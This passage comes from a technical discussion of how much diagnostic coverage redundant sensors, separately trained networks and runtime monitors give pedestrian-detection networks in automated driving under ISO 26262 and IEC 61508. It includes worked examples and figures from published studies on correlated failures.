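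Buerkle and colleagues write that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor. They use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and their check works as follows:

1. Divide the area around the car into a grid of cells.
2. Leave out lidar points from the ground and from things the car can pass under.
3. Use the remaining points to estimate the probability that each cell contains an obstacle.
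4. Look for cells that are probably occupied but that no reported object covers.

An occupied cell with no reported object may be a pedestrian the network missed, or it may be a bush, so a designer has to decide which such cells matter. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) takes the tolerances for its comparison of perception outputs from a hazard analysis. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that ignores disagreements outside a region of interest. In one test, a wooden dummy stood in front of a model vehicle but outside that region. The lidar camera detected it but the stereo camera didn't, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

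The grid also limits which position errors the check can find. The smallest error that it is guaranteed to detect is

dx_min = √2 × (c + δ) + u

where c is the width of a cell, δ is a safety margin for noise, and u allows for uncertainty about the object's edge. With cells and a margin of 20 centimetres each, this comes to 57 centimetres plus u. Buerkle and colleagues treat an error of one metre, about half the width of a lane, as large enough to be dangerous, because it can move a pedestrian from the pavement onto the road or the reverse.

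They also tested their monitor in a driving simulator and report that it reliably detects position and speed errors large enough to be dangerous in realistic situations. These tests don't give the engineer a coverage figure for her network, because no network was involved. The researchers added errors to a perfect list of objects from the simulator, and those errors may differ in size and frequency from the ones a real network would produce. The tests also included only position and speed errors, because the researchers had studied missed objects in earlier work with a different kind of grid.

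### When a second sensor matches the rationality check

Comparing camera and lidar resembles ISO's rationality check quite closely. The sensors measure different properties, and a model converts both into the positions of objects. If a knock turns the camera slightly and shifts the measured position of every pedestrian by two metres, the camera's positions will no longer match the lidar's. This is a sensor offset, one of the faults that ISO names for the technique, and 90% diagnostic coverage is a reasonable starting point for it. The engineer still has to give a rationale for that figure, and could support it by injecting such offsets into recorded data.

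If the camera is working properly but the network misses the person in the dark coat, the same comparison may well catch the error, because lidar provides its own light and dusk makes little difference to it. But the 90% figure doesn't show how often the comparison would catch such misses, since the faults behind it were drifts, offsets and stuck values. The engineer needs to know how often the lidar check succeeds in scenes where the network has failed.

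Possenti and colleagues divide problems between the two standards in a similar way, classing hardware, calibration and software problems in sensors as faults under ISO 26262, and weather as a performance limitation or triggering condition under ISO 21448. Suppose a comparison with radar reveals that the camera has stopped detecting people because its images are blurred. The engineer can count detecting this failure towards diagnostic coverage if a damaged lens caused the blur, but not if fog did, even though the images may look much the same.

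### Fog, occlusion and other shared conditions

ISO warns that a comparison of two sensors can miss a common cause failure, for instance when one analogue-to-digital converter reads both and corrupts both results in the same way. Fog can also affect a camera and a lidar at the same time, even if their electronics are separate. Possenti and colleagues describe rain and fog as problems for both, because droplets scatter the lidar's laser light and block the camera's view. Bad weather affects radar much less, but reflections can make it report objects that aren't there, which means more false alarms.

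Suppose the lidar check catches 95% of the people the network misses in clear weather, but only 40% in fog. If 10% of the misses happen in fog, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. If 60% of them happen in fog, it is 62%. The weights are shares of the network's *misses*, which can be very different from shares of driving time. Fog could make up 2% of the driving and most of the misses, so the coverage measured with a test fleet that drives mainly in sunshine would be too high.

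*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) contrasts two statistical models for errors in redundant sensors. The binomial model treats the errors as independent, while the beta-binomial model allows for dependence between them. If each sensor misses a share p of all pedestrians, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of one sensor's misses that the other catches in the beta-binomial model is

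C = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

With p = 1% and no correlation, this gives 99%. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives 89%, so the undetected share is 11 times as large. The engineer can't get ρ from the data sheets of the two sensors, because it depends on the scenes in which the sensors work.

Occlusion can affect two sensors at once, and better sensors don't remove it. If a camera and a lidar sit next to each other behind the windscreen, a parked van hides the same child from both. Both outputs show an empty road, so the comparison raises no alarm. Mounting the sensors further apart helps a little. Driving slowly past parked vans also helps a little, but it isn't a diagnostic.

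### A check with a guaranteed range

One design avoids the question of how often the network fails. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier system called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar algorithm looks for obstacles and overrides the network if it has missed one. The algorithm is simple enough to analyse mathematically. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

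y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an adult 1.7 metres tall up to 80 metres away, and a child one metre tall up to 45 metres away.

The designer can turn this into a speed limit. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 45 metres from about 83 kilometres per hour. Below that speed, it can stop for the child whether or not the network has detected her.

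The guarantee holds only under the algorithm's stated conditions, so a designer would still have to deal with fog and parked vans. Bansal and colleagues also note that Perception Simplex detects obstacles without identifying them and can respond only with a full stop, which makes the car cautious even when the network is right. But within those conditions, the designer can say exactly which missed pedestrians the check will catch, without knowing how often the network misses them.

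## Comparing and voting between separately trained networks

A second network can do things that a simple obstacle detector can't, such as telling a pedestrian from a post. The engineer could train one separately, run both networks on every image, and slow the car when they disagree. This design seems to qualify for the best diagnostic coverage rating in ISO 26262-5, where the comparator, the majority voter and diversified software redundancy are all rated high (99%).

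### Conditions in the descriptions

In ISO 26262, the comparator is meant to detect "(non-simultaneous) failures in independent hardware or software" by comparing the outputs continuously or at regular intervals. If both networks miss the person in the dark coat, they fail at the same time and their outputs agree, so the technique's stated aim doesn't cover this case.

The majority voter detects and masks (outvotes) failures "in one of at least three channels". If two of three networks make the same mistake, the voter masks the third network's correct output.

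Common mode failures can reduce the coverage of diversified software redundancy, so ISO suggests adding a separate watchdog processor that sends questions to the main one and checks the answers. This helps with faults in the shared processor, but not with a scene that both networks get wrong.

All three ratings therefore assume that the channels rarely fail together. This is often reasonable for hardware, since a solder joint in one processor is unlikely to crack in the same second as a joint in another. If the channels are two networks processing the same street scene, the engineer needs evidence that they rarely fail together.

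### The coverage of a two-network comparator

Suppose the car acts on network A, and network B serves only as a check. The comparator's coverage of A's wrong outputs is

C = 1 − P(B fails in the same way | A fails)

Two networks fail "in the same way" when their wrong outputs are close enough that the comparator finds no difference. If A places a pedestrian 20 metres too far away and B places the same pedestrian 10 metres too near, both are wrong, but the comparator detects the difference. If A misses a pedestrian completely, B fails in the same way only if it misses the pedestrian too.

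If networks A and B each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, B misses 1% of the people A misses, and the coverage is 99%. If B misses 30% of the people A misses, the coverage is 70%. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, both networks miss one in the first case and 30 in the second, and the comparator can't detect those misses. Testing A and B separately can't distinguish the two cases, because each network misses 1% of pedestrians in both.

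The match between 99% and ISO's high rating is a coincidence. Two independent networks that each miss 5% of pedestrians would have 95% coverage.

### Disagreement thresholds

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the comparator needs a tolerance. Suppose each network's estimate of a pedestrian's position varies around the true value with a standard deviation of one metre. If the errors are independent, the difference between two networks' estimates has a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres.

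A healthy pair would exceed a five-metre threshold by chance about once in 2,500 comparisons. At 30 images per second with one pedestrian in view, that is 44 false alarms an hour. A seven-metre threshold reduces this to about one in 12 hours, but many errors between five and seven metres will go undetected.

The tolerance also hides small errors caused by chip faults, which comparing two identical copies would reveal. Separate training makes a comparator better at catching wrong outputs but worse at catching hardware faults, which are the faults the 99% rating applies to.

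For missed pedestrians, the threshold is the confidence score at which a network reports a person. If the engineer lowers B's threshold, B will report more of the people A misses, but it will also mistake more bins and bushes for people. The comparator can't determine which network is right, so the car slows down for the bins and bushes too.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced the same question long before neural networks. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits the idea to Chen and Avizienis, who took it from redundant hardware. By the mid-1980s, two-program systems controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Reliability calculations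 for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

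In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

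Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the common faults came from an unclear specification, and in their first analysis they found that all of these faults involved programs from both universities.

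The published counts also show what coverage a comparator would have achieved. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20 failed on every one of those tests. If the two programs gave the same wrong outputs, program 20's coverage of program 8 would be zero. Program 20 failed 936 times, and program 8 was right on 613 of those tests, so program 8's coverage of program 20 would be 65%.

These two programs were a worse pair than average. For two programs picked at random from the 27, the counts imply an average coverage of at least 98%, compared with about 99.95% under independence. A comparator would therefore still have caught nearly all failures, although the independence assumption could understate the undetected ones by a factor of up to 36. Knight and Leveson conclude that the method's reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method never works.

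### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explain such results without any copying between teams. Their model starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program. Two programs chosen separately both fail with probability

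P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance over inputs. Dividing by p gives the probability that B fails when A does, so the average coverage, if failures on the same input look alike, is

C = 1 − p − Var(θ)/p

Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in most applications. They compare varying difficulty to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

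The effect is much larger for rare failures. Suppose one pedestrian in 30 is hard to see, perhaps because of a dark coat at dusk. Each of these pedestrians would be missed by 30% of the networks that a competent team might train, and no network misses anyone else. Each network then misses 1% of all pedestrians, and both networks in a pair miss the same 0.3%. The coverage is 70%, as in the earlier example, even if the two teams had no contact.

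*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to versions that improve through debugging and examines a possible trade-off in which each version becomes more reliable but the versions become less diverse. Something similar could happen if the engineer adds the same difficult scenes to both networks' training data.

### Two-out-of-three voting

With three networks and a majority vote, the car misses a pedestrian when at least two networks do. For a pedestrian with difficulty θ, the probability of a miss is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. The table compares independent misses with the example of one hard pedestrian in 30.

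| Share of pedestrians missed | Independent misses | One hard pedestrian in 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By one network | 1% | 1% |
| By a two-out-of-three vote | 0.03% | 0.72% |
| By all three networks | 0.0001% | 0.09% |

The vote would remove 97% of the misses if the networks failed independently, but it removes only 28% in the example. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls the ratio of the actual gain to the gain expected under independence *redundancy effectiveness*, which is about 29% in this example.

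In the same example, a comparator detects 70% of A's misses, because B is right in those cases. A voter corrects only 49% of them (0.7 × 0.7), because both B and C must be right. If the car also slows down whenever the three networks disagree, the coverage rises to 91%, because the system then overlooks only people whom all three miss. Slowing down at every disagreement also causes more false alarms.

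Voting makes errors more likely on inputs that most networks get wrong. If 60% of networks would miss a particular person, a majority vote among three has a 65% chance of missing that person. Eckhardt and Lee show that if there are enough such inputs, adding versions can make a system worse overall. They also work through a milder case with an assumed distribution of difficulty and an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. Five versions reduce the failure probability about a hundredfold, but would reduce it by a factor of more than 100,000 if they failed independently.

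*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a voter cannot identify which one.

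### How often neural networks fail together

The most useful measurements for the engineer come from object detectors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They counted an error whenever a detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. A small detector called YOLOv8n was wrong on 19.4% of objects.

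Their measure Cov_OD is one minus the average share of objects on which every detector is wrong. This makes it possible to estimate the coverage of YOLOv8n's errors by a second detector:

C ≈ 1 − (1 − Cov_OD) / 19.4%

With FCOS, a detector of a different design, Cov_OD is 0.922. Both detectors are wrong on 7.8% of objects, so the coverage is 1 − 7.8/19.4, or about 60%. The last column of the table gives the share of objects on which exactly one detector is wrong, which is how often a comparator would signal a disagreement.

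| Check on YOLOv8n | Both wrong | Coverage of YOLOv8n's errors | Disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | 7.8% | 60% | 19% |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% | 51% | 18% |
| RetinaNet | 10.0% | 48% | 14% |
| YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 25% | 9% |
| SSD | 15.3% | 21% | 12% |
| YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 20% | 9% |
| YOLOv8n with a camera 30 cm to the left | 15.5% | 20% | 8% |

None of these pairs comes near 90% coverage, and the best only just reaches the standards' threshold for low coverage. A second network of a different design usually raises coverage, but SSD raises it barely more than models from YOLOv8n's own family do. The pairs with the best coverage also disagree most often. A car that slowed down for every disagreement between YOLOv8n and FCOS would slow down for about one object in five.

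The coverage figures are probably a little too high, because false detections by the second detector increase the total number of objects and make the shared errors look rarer. The figures also combine missed objects with false detections. These detectors are much less accurate than a car would need, and the errors of a better pair could overlap to a different extent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. They varied, one at a time, whether the two networks shared training images, design and starting weights. The correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 with the same images and 0.58 with different ones. Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference.

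The formula for two sensors, C = (1 − p)(1 − ρ), also applies to two networks with equal error rates. Here the rates were about 9% and 10%, which gives a coverage of 26% for networks trained on the same images and 38% for networks trained on different ones. A comparator might detect more errors than this, since two networks that both misread a letter can still give different answers. This doesn't help with missed pedestrians, because two networks that both miss a pedestrian give the same output.

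The same experiments suggest that comparison helps least when the networks are confident. The correlation was at least 0.96 for the half of the letters on which the two networks were surest, and between 0.25 and 0.45 for the least certain eighth. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks an object from different directions reduced the correlation more effectively, though not to the level independence would require.

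*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that two convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) made strongly correlated errors on small photographs. The networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of other methods, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. A very different algorithm may therefore be a more independent check, but it is useful only if it is also good enough at finding pedestrians.

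*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an average error correlation of about 0.25 across language models. Pairing models from different families changed the amount of shared error by less than one percentage point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. If the same is true of pedestrian detectors, improving both networks would reduce misses but could lower the comparator's coverage of those that remain.

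### The case for redundancy

A coverage of 50% would still halve the number of undetected misses. That could be well worth the cost of a second network to a car maker, even though it falls short of a low rating. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can bring useful gains even if the versions are not independent, and by Littlewood and Miller, who argued that different development methods may improve reliability.

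Clause 10.2.4 of the technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely. It lists many ways to make networks differ:

- different teams, labelling rules and training data;
- a different formulation of the problem, or a different AI technology;
- different sensors, hardware and self-checks.

Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that using different training data helps more than changing the network design. Different labelling rules could also matter, because two networks trained on separate images will both miss people with umbrellas if both datasets label those people as street furniture.

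The technical report also allows a designer to argue that redundant networks are free from common cause failures, if verification, validation and simulation demonstrate this. The measurements above make complete freedom from such failures hard to believe. Simulation can more plausibly show how often two networks fail together in the simulated scenes.

Very low overlap also takes many tests to prove. Suppose the engineer can accept one joint failure in 100 million cases. If the networks were independent, she would only need to show that each fails less than once in 10,000 cases, which takes tens of thousands of tests. But she also has to show that the correlation is low enough. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, that takes about 270 million tests at their lowest confidence level, nearly as many as the 300 million needed to test the pair directly.

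*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) suggests that a wrong output from one of three or more redundant networks could count as a safe fault in the sense ISO 26262 uses for hardware. A flow diagram in Annex B of ISO 26262-5 allows designers to class a hardware fault as safe if it can violate a safety goal only together with at least two other independent faults, unless the safety concept shows that the combination is relevant.

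They require the networks to work independently, run on sufficiently independent elements, and have their own mechanisms for detecting faults and stopping safely. The networks must also differ in their inputs, or in their model, training data and development team. Each network may still need the measures against systematic failures that the original SIL or ASIL requires.

However, ISO counts *independent* faults that are present at the same time. If one dark coat makes three networks fail, the failures share a cause and don't count as three independent faults. In the example with one hard pedestrian in 30, all three networks miss the same 0.09% of pedestrians, which is 900 times the share they would all miss if their failures were independent. The proposal is sound if its first condition holds, but using different designs and data doesn't by itself establish that condition.

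### Can the beta factor be reused?

Hardware engineers have a standard method for channels that are not fully independent. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channels. If each of two channels fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

P(both fail) ≈ βp + p²

Gottschalk and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for two networks, with the error correlation ρ in place of β, so the same arithmetic applies. When p is small, a comparator's coverage is about 1 − β, and 70% coverage corresponds to a β of about 30%.

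The usual *values* of β don't carry over to neural networks. For hardware, engineers typically estimate β at a few per cent, using a checklist that covers factors such as physical separation, diversity and the environment. Two networks on separate circuit boards with separate power supplies could score well on much of that checklist and still miss the same person. In the letter experiments, the correlations that take β's place were 0.58 and 0.71.

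Even a measured β can give the wrong miss rate for a vote among three networks. The basic method assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. With β = 30% and p = 1%, it predicts that a two-out-of-three vote will miss about 0.31% of pedestrians. In the example with one hard pedestrian in 30, the vote misses 0.72%, because two networks often miss a hard pedestrian that the third detects. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubt that a single coefficient can describe failures whose overlap varies from one input to another. The engineer would need to measure the miss rate of the vote itself, separately for conditions such as dusk and fog.

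The search for shared causes is easier to reuse. The common cause annex in IEC's 2025 draft of the new Part 2 includes an explicitly non-exhaustive table of "common cause initiators", so an engineer could add entries for the two networks, such as overlapping training images, the same labelling contractor or a common pretrained network. The camera belongs on the list too. Possenti and colleagues warn that software faults can freeze or delay images before any comparison, and that a calibration fault can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. If both networks receive the same frozen image, their outputs may agree even though the image is out of date.

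## Monitors that estimate whether a network can be trusted

A monitor can also work without a second detector, by using the camera image or the network's internal values to estimate how likely the pedestrian detector is to be wrong.

### The main kinds

*Confidence and uncertainty scores* come from the network itself. A classifier usually divides 100% among the possible answers, and the largest share serves as its confidence. An uncertainty score takes more work to compute. One way is to run the network several times, with some units switched off at random each time, and measure how much the answers vary.

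*Out-of-distribution detectors* look for input unlike the training data, because networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar input. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector that measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.

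*Learned failure predictors* are small networks trained on examples of the main network's successes and failures. *TRIM* describes one for a lidar detector. The predictor takes a few statistics of the detector's activations, such as their mean and maximum, from each of several successive frames, and outputs a probability that the detector has missed at least one road user.

### From score to safe reaction

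Suppose the network has to decide whether part of an image shows a person, a post or a hedge. A monitor based on confidence works as follows:

1. **Score.** The network's raw scores for the three answers are 2.4, 2.1 and 0. The softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σe^(z_j), turns these raw scores z into shares of 55%, 40% and 5%. The anomaly score is one minus the largest share, or 0.45.
2. **Threshold.** On recorded drives, 1% of the network's correct answers had an anomaly score above 0.40, so the engineer chose 0.40 as the threshold.
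3. **Alarm.** The score of 0.45 is above the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.
4. **Safe reaction.** The car slows down until the score falls again.

The engineer used only correct answers to choose the threshold, so she knows roughly how often the monitor will raise a false alarm but not how many errors it will catch. More sophisticated ways of setting thresholds can have the same limitation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set alarm thresholds for robots. The method guarantees a maximum false alarm rate for successful runs in familiar conditions, but not a minimum share of failures caught.

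If the anomaly score is one minus the network's confidence, and the network is 97% sure that a person in a dark coat is a hedge, the score is only 0.03 and the car keeps driving. In *TRIM*'s tests, the detector's highest confidence score in each frame was worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects, probably because those frames contain more objects, so at least one of them tends to get a high score.

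### The circular note on on-line monitoring

The row in the diagnostic tables closest to these monitors is "failure detection by on-line monitoring". It is typically used for much simpler checks than a confidence score. For example, Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* applies it, with a low rating, to reading a chip's registers at intervals and sensing the state of its pins.

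The row's 60% depends on the coverage of the failure detection, which is the figure the engineer wanted from the table. Suppose her monitor catches 50% of the network's errors with a threshold of 0.40, and 10% with 0.60. Both versions are on-line monitoring, so the row gives them the same rating, and only a measurement can distinguish them. Once she has that measurement, ISO's row adds nothing to it, and IEC's row only sets a maximum on the coverage she can claim.

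The row can still be useful for faults in the chip. *ESupNNet* (2026) presents a learned monitor that reads an image classifier's raw scores to detect misclassifications caused by flipped bits in the weights. It reports a detection accuracy of over 90% and an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because these errors come from hardware faults, an engineer could build on such an experiment to justify a diagnostic coverage claim. The engineer would need the share of dangerous errors that the monitor detects, because accuracy also counts correct outputs that it didn't flag.

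### Three quantities that look alike

Papers on these monitors report detection rates that can mean quite different things:

- the share of *unfamiliar inputs* flagged;
- the share of *wrong outputs* flagged;
- the share of *dangerous wrong outputs* flagged *in time* for the car to react.

Only the share of dangerous wrong outputs flagged in time resembles diagnostic coverage, though it still isn't a share of a hardware failure rate.

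The invented figures below are for an out-of-distribution detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. Within each group, the detector is no more likely to flag a wrong output than a correct one.

| | Unfamiliar images | Familiar images | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Images flagged | 1,900 | 980 | 2,880 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
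| Wrong outputs flagged | 380 | 6 | 386 |
| Dangerous wrong outputs | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Dangerous wrong outputs flagged in time | 59 | 1 | 60 |

The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images but only 39% of wrong outputs, and it flags only 20% of dangerous wrong outputs in time. The network is wrong on 20% of unfamiliar images and 0.6% of familiar ones. But familiar images are so common that they account for most of the errors, and the detector almost never raises an alarm on them.

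Whether a missed detection is dangerous depends on the rest of the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead. A tracker keeps objects from earlier images, so it loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 images per second, the 14 misses take about half a second, and an alarm on the last image would come too late.

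The tracker also gives the monitor several chances. If the monitor flags 30% of missed images, each independently of the others, it has a 96% chance of flagging at least one of the first nine. But nine images taken within a third of a second look much alike, so a monitor that fails to flag one will probably fail to flag the others. The engineer has to measure coverage per dangerous event because she can't calculate it from the rate per image.

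### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Early evaluations concentrated on unfamiliar input. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common set of test cases and seven metrics for such monitors, which it calls supervisors. In one test, a network that was 91.9% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten classes received 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones from another collection. A confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar images caught 28.4% of the unfamiliar ones. The supervisor had to reject 77% of all images to bring accuracy on the rest back to 91.9%.

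Their other supervisor was trained on driving-simulator images of sunny motorways. It separated sunny motorways perfectly from foggy motorways and from city streets. The test did not include an object detector, so it did not measure how many wrong outputs the supervisor would have caught.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested whether flagging unfamiliar input is a good substitute for flagging errors. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs and simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector from the known labels. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

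The perfect detector also rejected correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that treats every brightened image as unfamiliar would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

The 7% probably makes the detector look better than it would be on most roads, where unfamiliar images are much rarer than in such tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. With 10,000 images of each, a detector that flags all the new images and none of the familiar ones catches 94% of the errors. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 new ones, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

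Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

### How many errors recent monitors catch

Dario and colleagues judged their three monitors this way, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor used fixed rules to check that the aircraft's position and angles were within the approved limits for landing. The second was the detector that measures four image properties. The third compared the network's internal values with the ranges they had taken when the network was right. The percentages below are calculated from the published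 results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% |
| Four image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors. A monitor that rejected 39% of images at random would catch about 39% of the errors, so the gain over random rejection is only about nine percentage points. Some of the alarms on correct outputs were still justified because the aircraft was outside the approved limits. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

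On artificially degraded images, the coverage of the image-property monitor ranged from 16% for one level of frosted blur to 100% for strong defocus blur, where it rejected every image. A single coverage figure for this monitor would mean little without a description of the mix of weather and camera problems it was measured on.

*TRIM* gives false alarm rates for a range of detection rates, which makes it more useful to an engineer. The test used 6,019 lidar frames from real drives. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car, or misplaced one there by more than three metres. Errors made up 15% of the frames.

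| Error frames caught | Good frames wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | Over 91% |

The monitor can reach 90% or even 99% coverage if the engineer sets the threshold low enough. At 90%, it would raise an alarm on about two-thirds of frames, and four out of five alarms would be false. False alarms are less of a problem for most hardware diagnostics. A memory test, for example, rarely fails on good memory. *TRIM* presents the monitor as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

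Some papers, including *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), don't report the false alarm rate. *LFA*'s failure predictor caught between 79% and 97% of error frames, depending on the detector and the set of driving images. Without the false alarm rate, these figures can't be compared with *TRIM*'s, even though they look much better. In *TRIM*'s tests, for example, the simple confidence monitor caught 98% of error frames by flagging 99% of the good ones as well.

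The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how much the safe reaction disrupts operation. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this rate for simulated robots. One monitor caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of the task. Its developers had aimed for false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but got 7.25% in the final test. Acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile only if the false alarm rate had been about 1% or less.

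More complex scores don't reliably solve the problem. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons for classifiers and finds that complex scores rarely beat simple confidence scores at detecting failures.

A score may also stop working when conditions change. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on unusual pictures, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 76% and its uncertainty score nearly doubled, which a monitor could detect. RT-DETR's accuracy fell by 69%, but its uncertainty score barely changed.

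### When the monitor is itself learned

A failure predictor is also a learned component, so it can have systematic failures too. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained the same monitor three times from different random starting points. Two versions reached an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.96, but the third stayed at 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This was a small study on tiny photographs, but results also varied in the more careful *TRIM* experiments. With a fixed threshold, the share of errors caught had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across three training runs. A coverage measurement therefore applies only to one trained copy of the monitor, and the engineer has to repeat it after retraining.

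The monitor can also share errors with the network it watches. If the labels mark people with umbrellas as street furniture, the monitor's training examples record the network's failures to detect them as correct behaviour, and the monitor learns not to flag those failures. Keser and Knoll found gaps in the labels of their own test data, including an unlabelled bicycle.

Bad input can mislead a network and its monitor at the same time. In the runway tests, strong image noise raised the network's error rate from 20% to 82%. The monitor that checked the network's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, down from 20% on clean images, because the noise had disturbed those values too.

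Henriksson and colleagues call this a catch-22 and ask whether supervising one learned component with another makes it any safer. They also point out that safety engineers often use two independently built components for the same job. As with two separately trained networks, the benefit depends on how often both fail together.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508-3

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, has an entry that looks directly relevant, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe report that it is marked as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same mark in that table.

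The entry predates modern machine learning. According to its description in Part 7 of the standard, AI can efficiently support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions, since developers may derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This fits a rule-based expert system much better than a trained network, whose weights nobody can check against a specification in this way.

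Braband and Schäbe read the entry as a warning against AI that reacts to faults in the control system, since such reactions would make the system unpredictable. They argue that the entry doesn't rule out AI that performs the control function itself, because that AI is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault.

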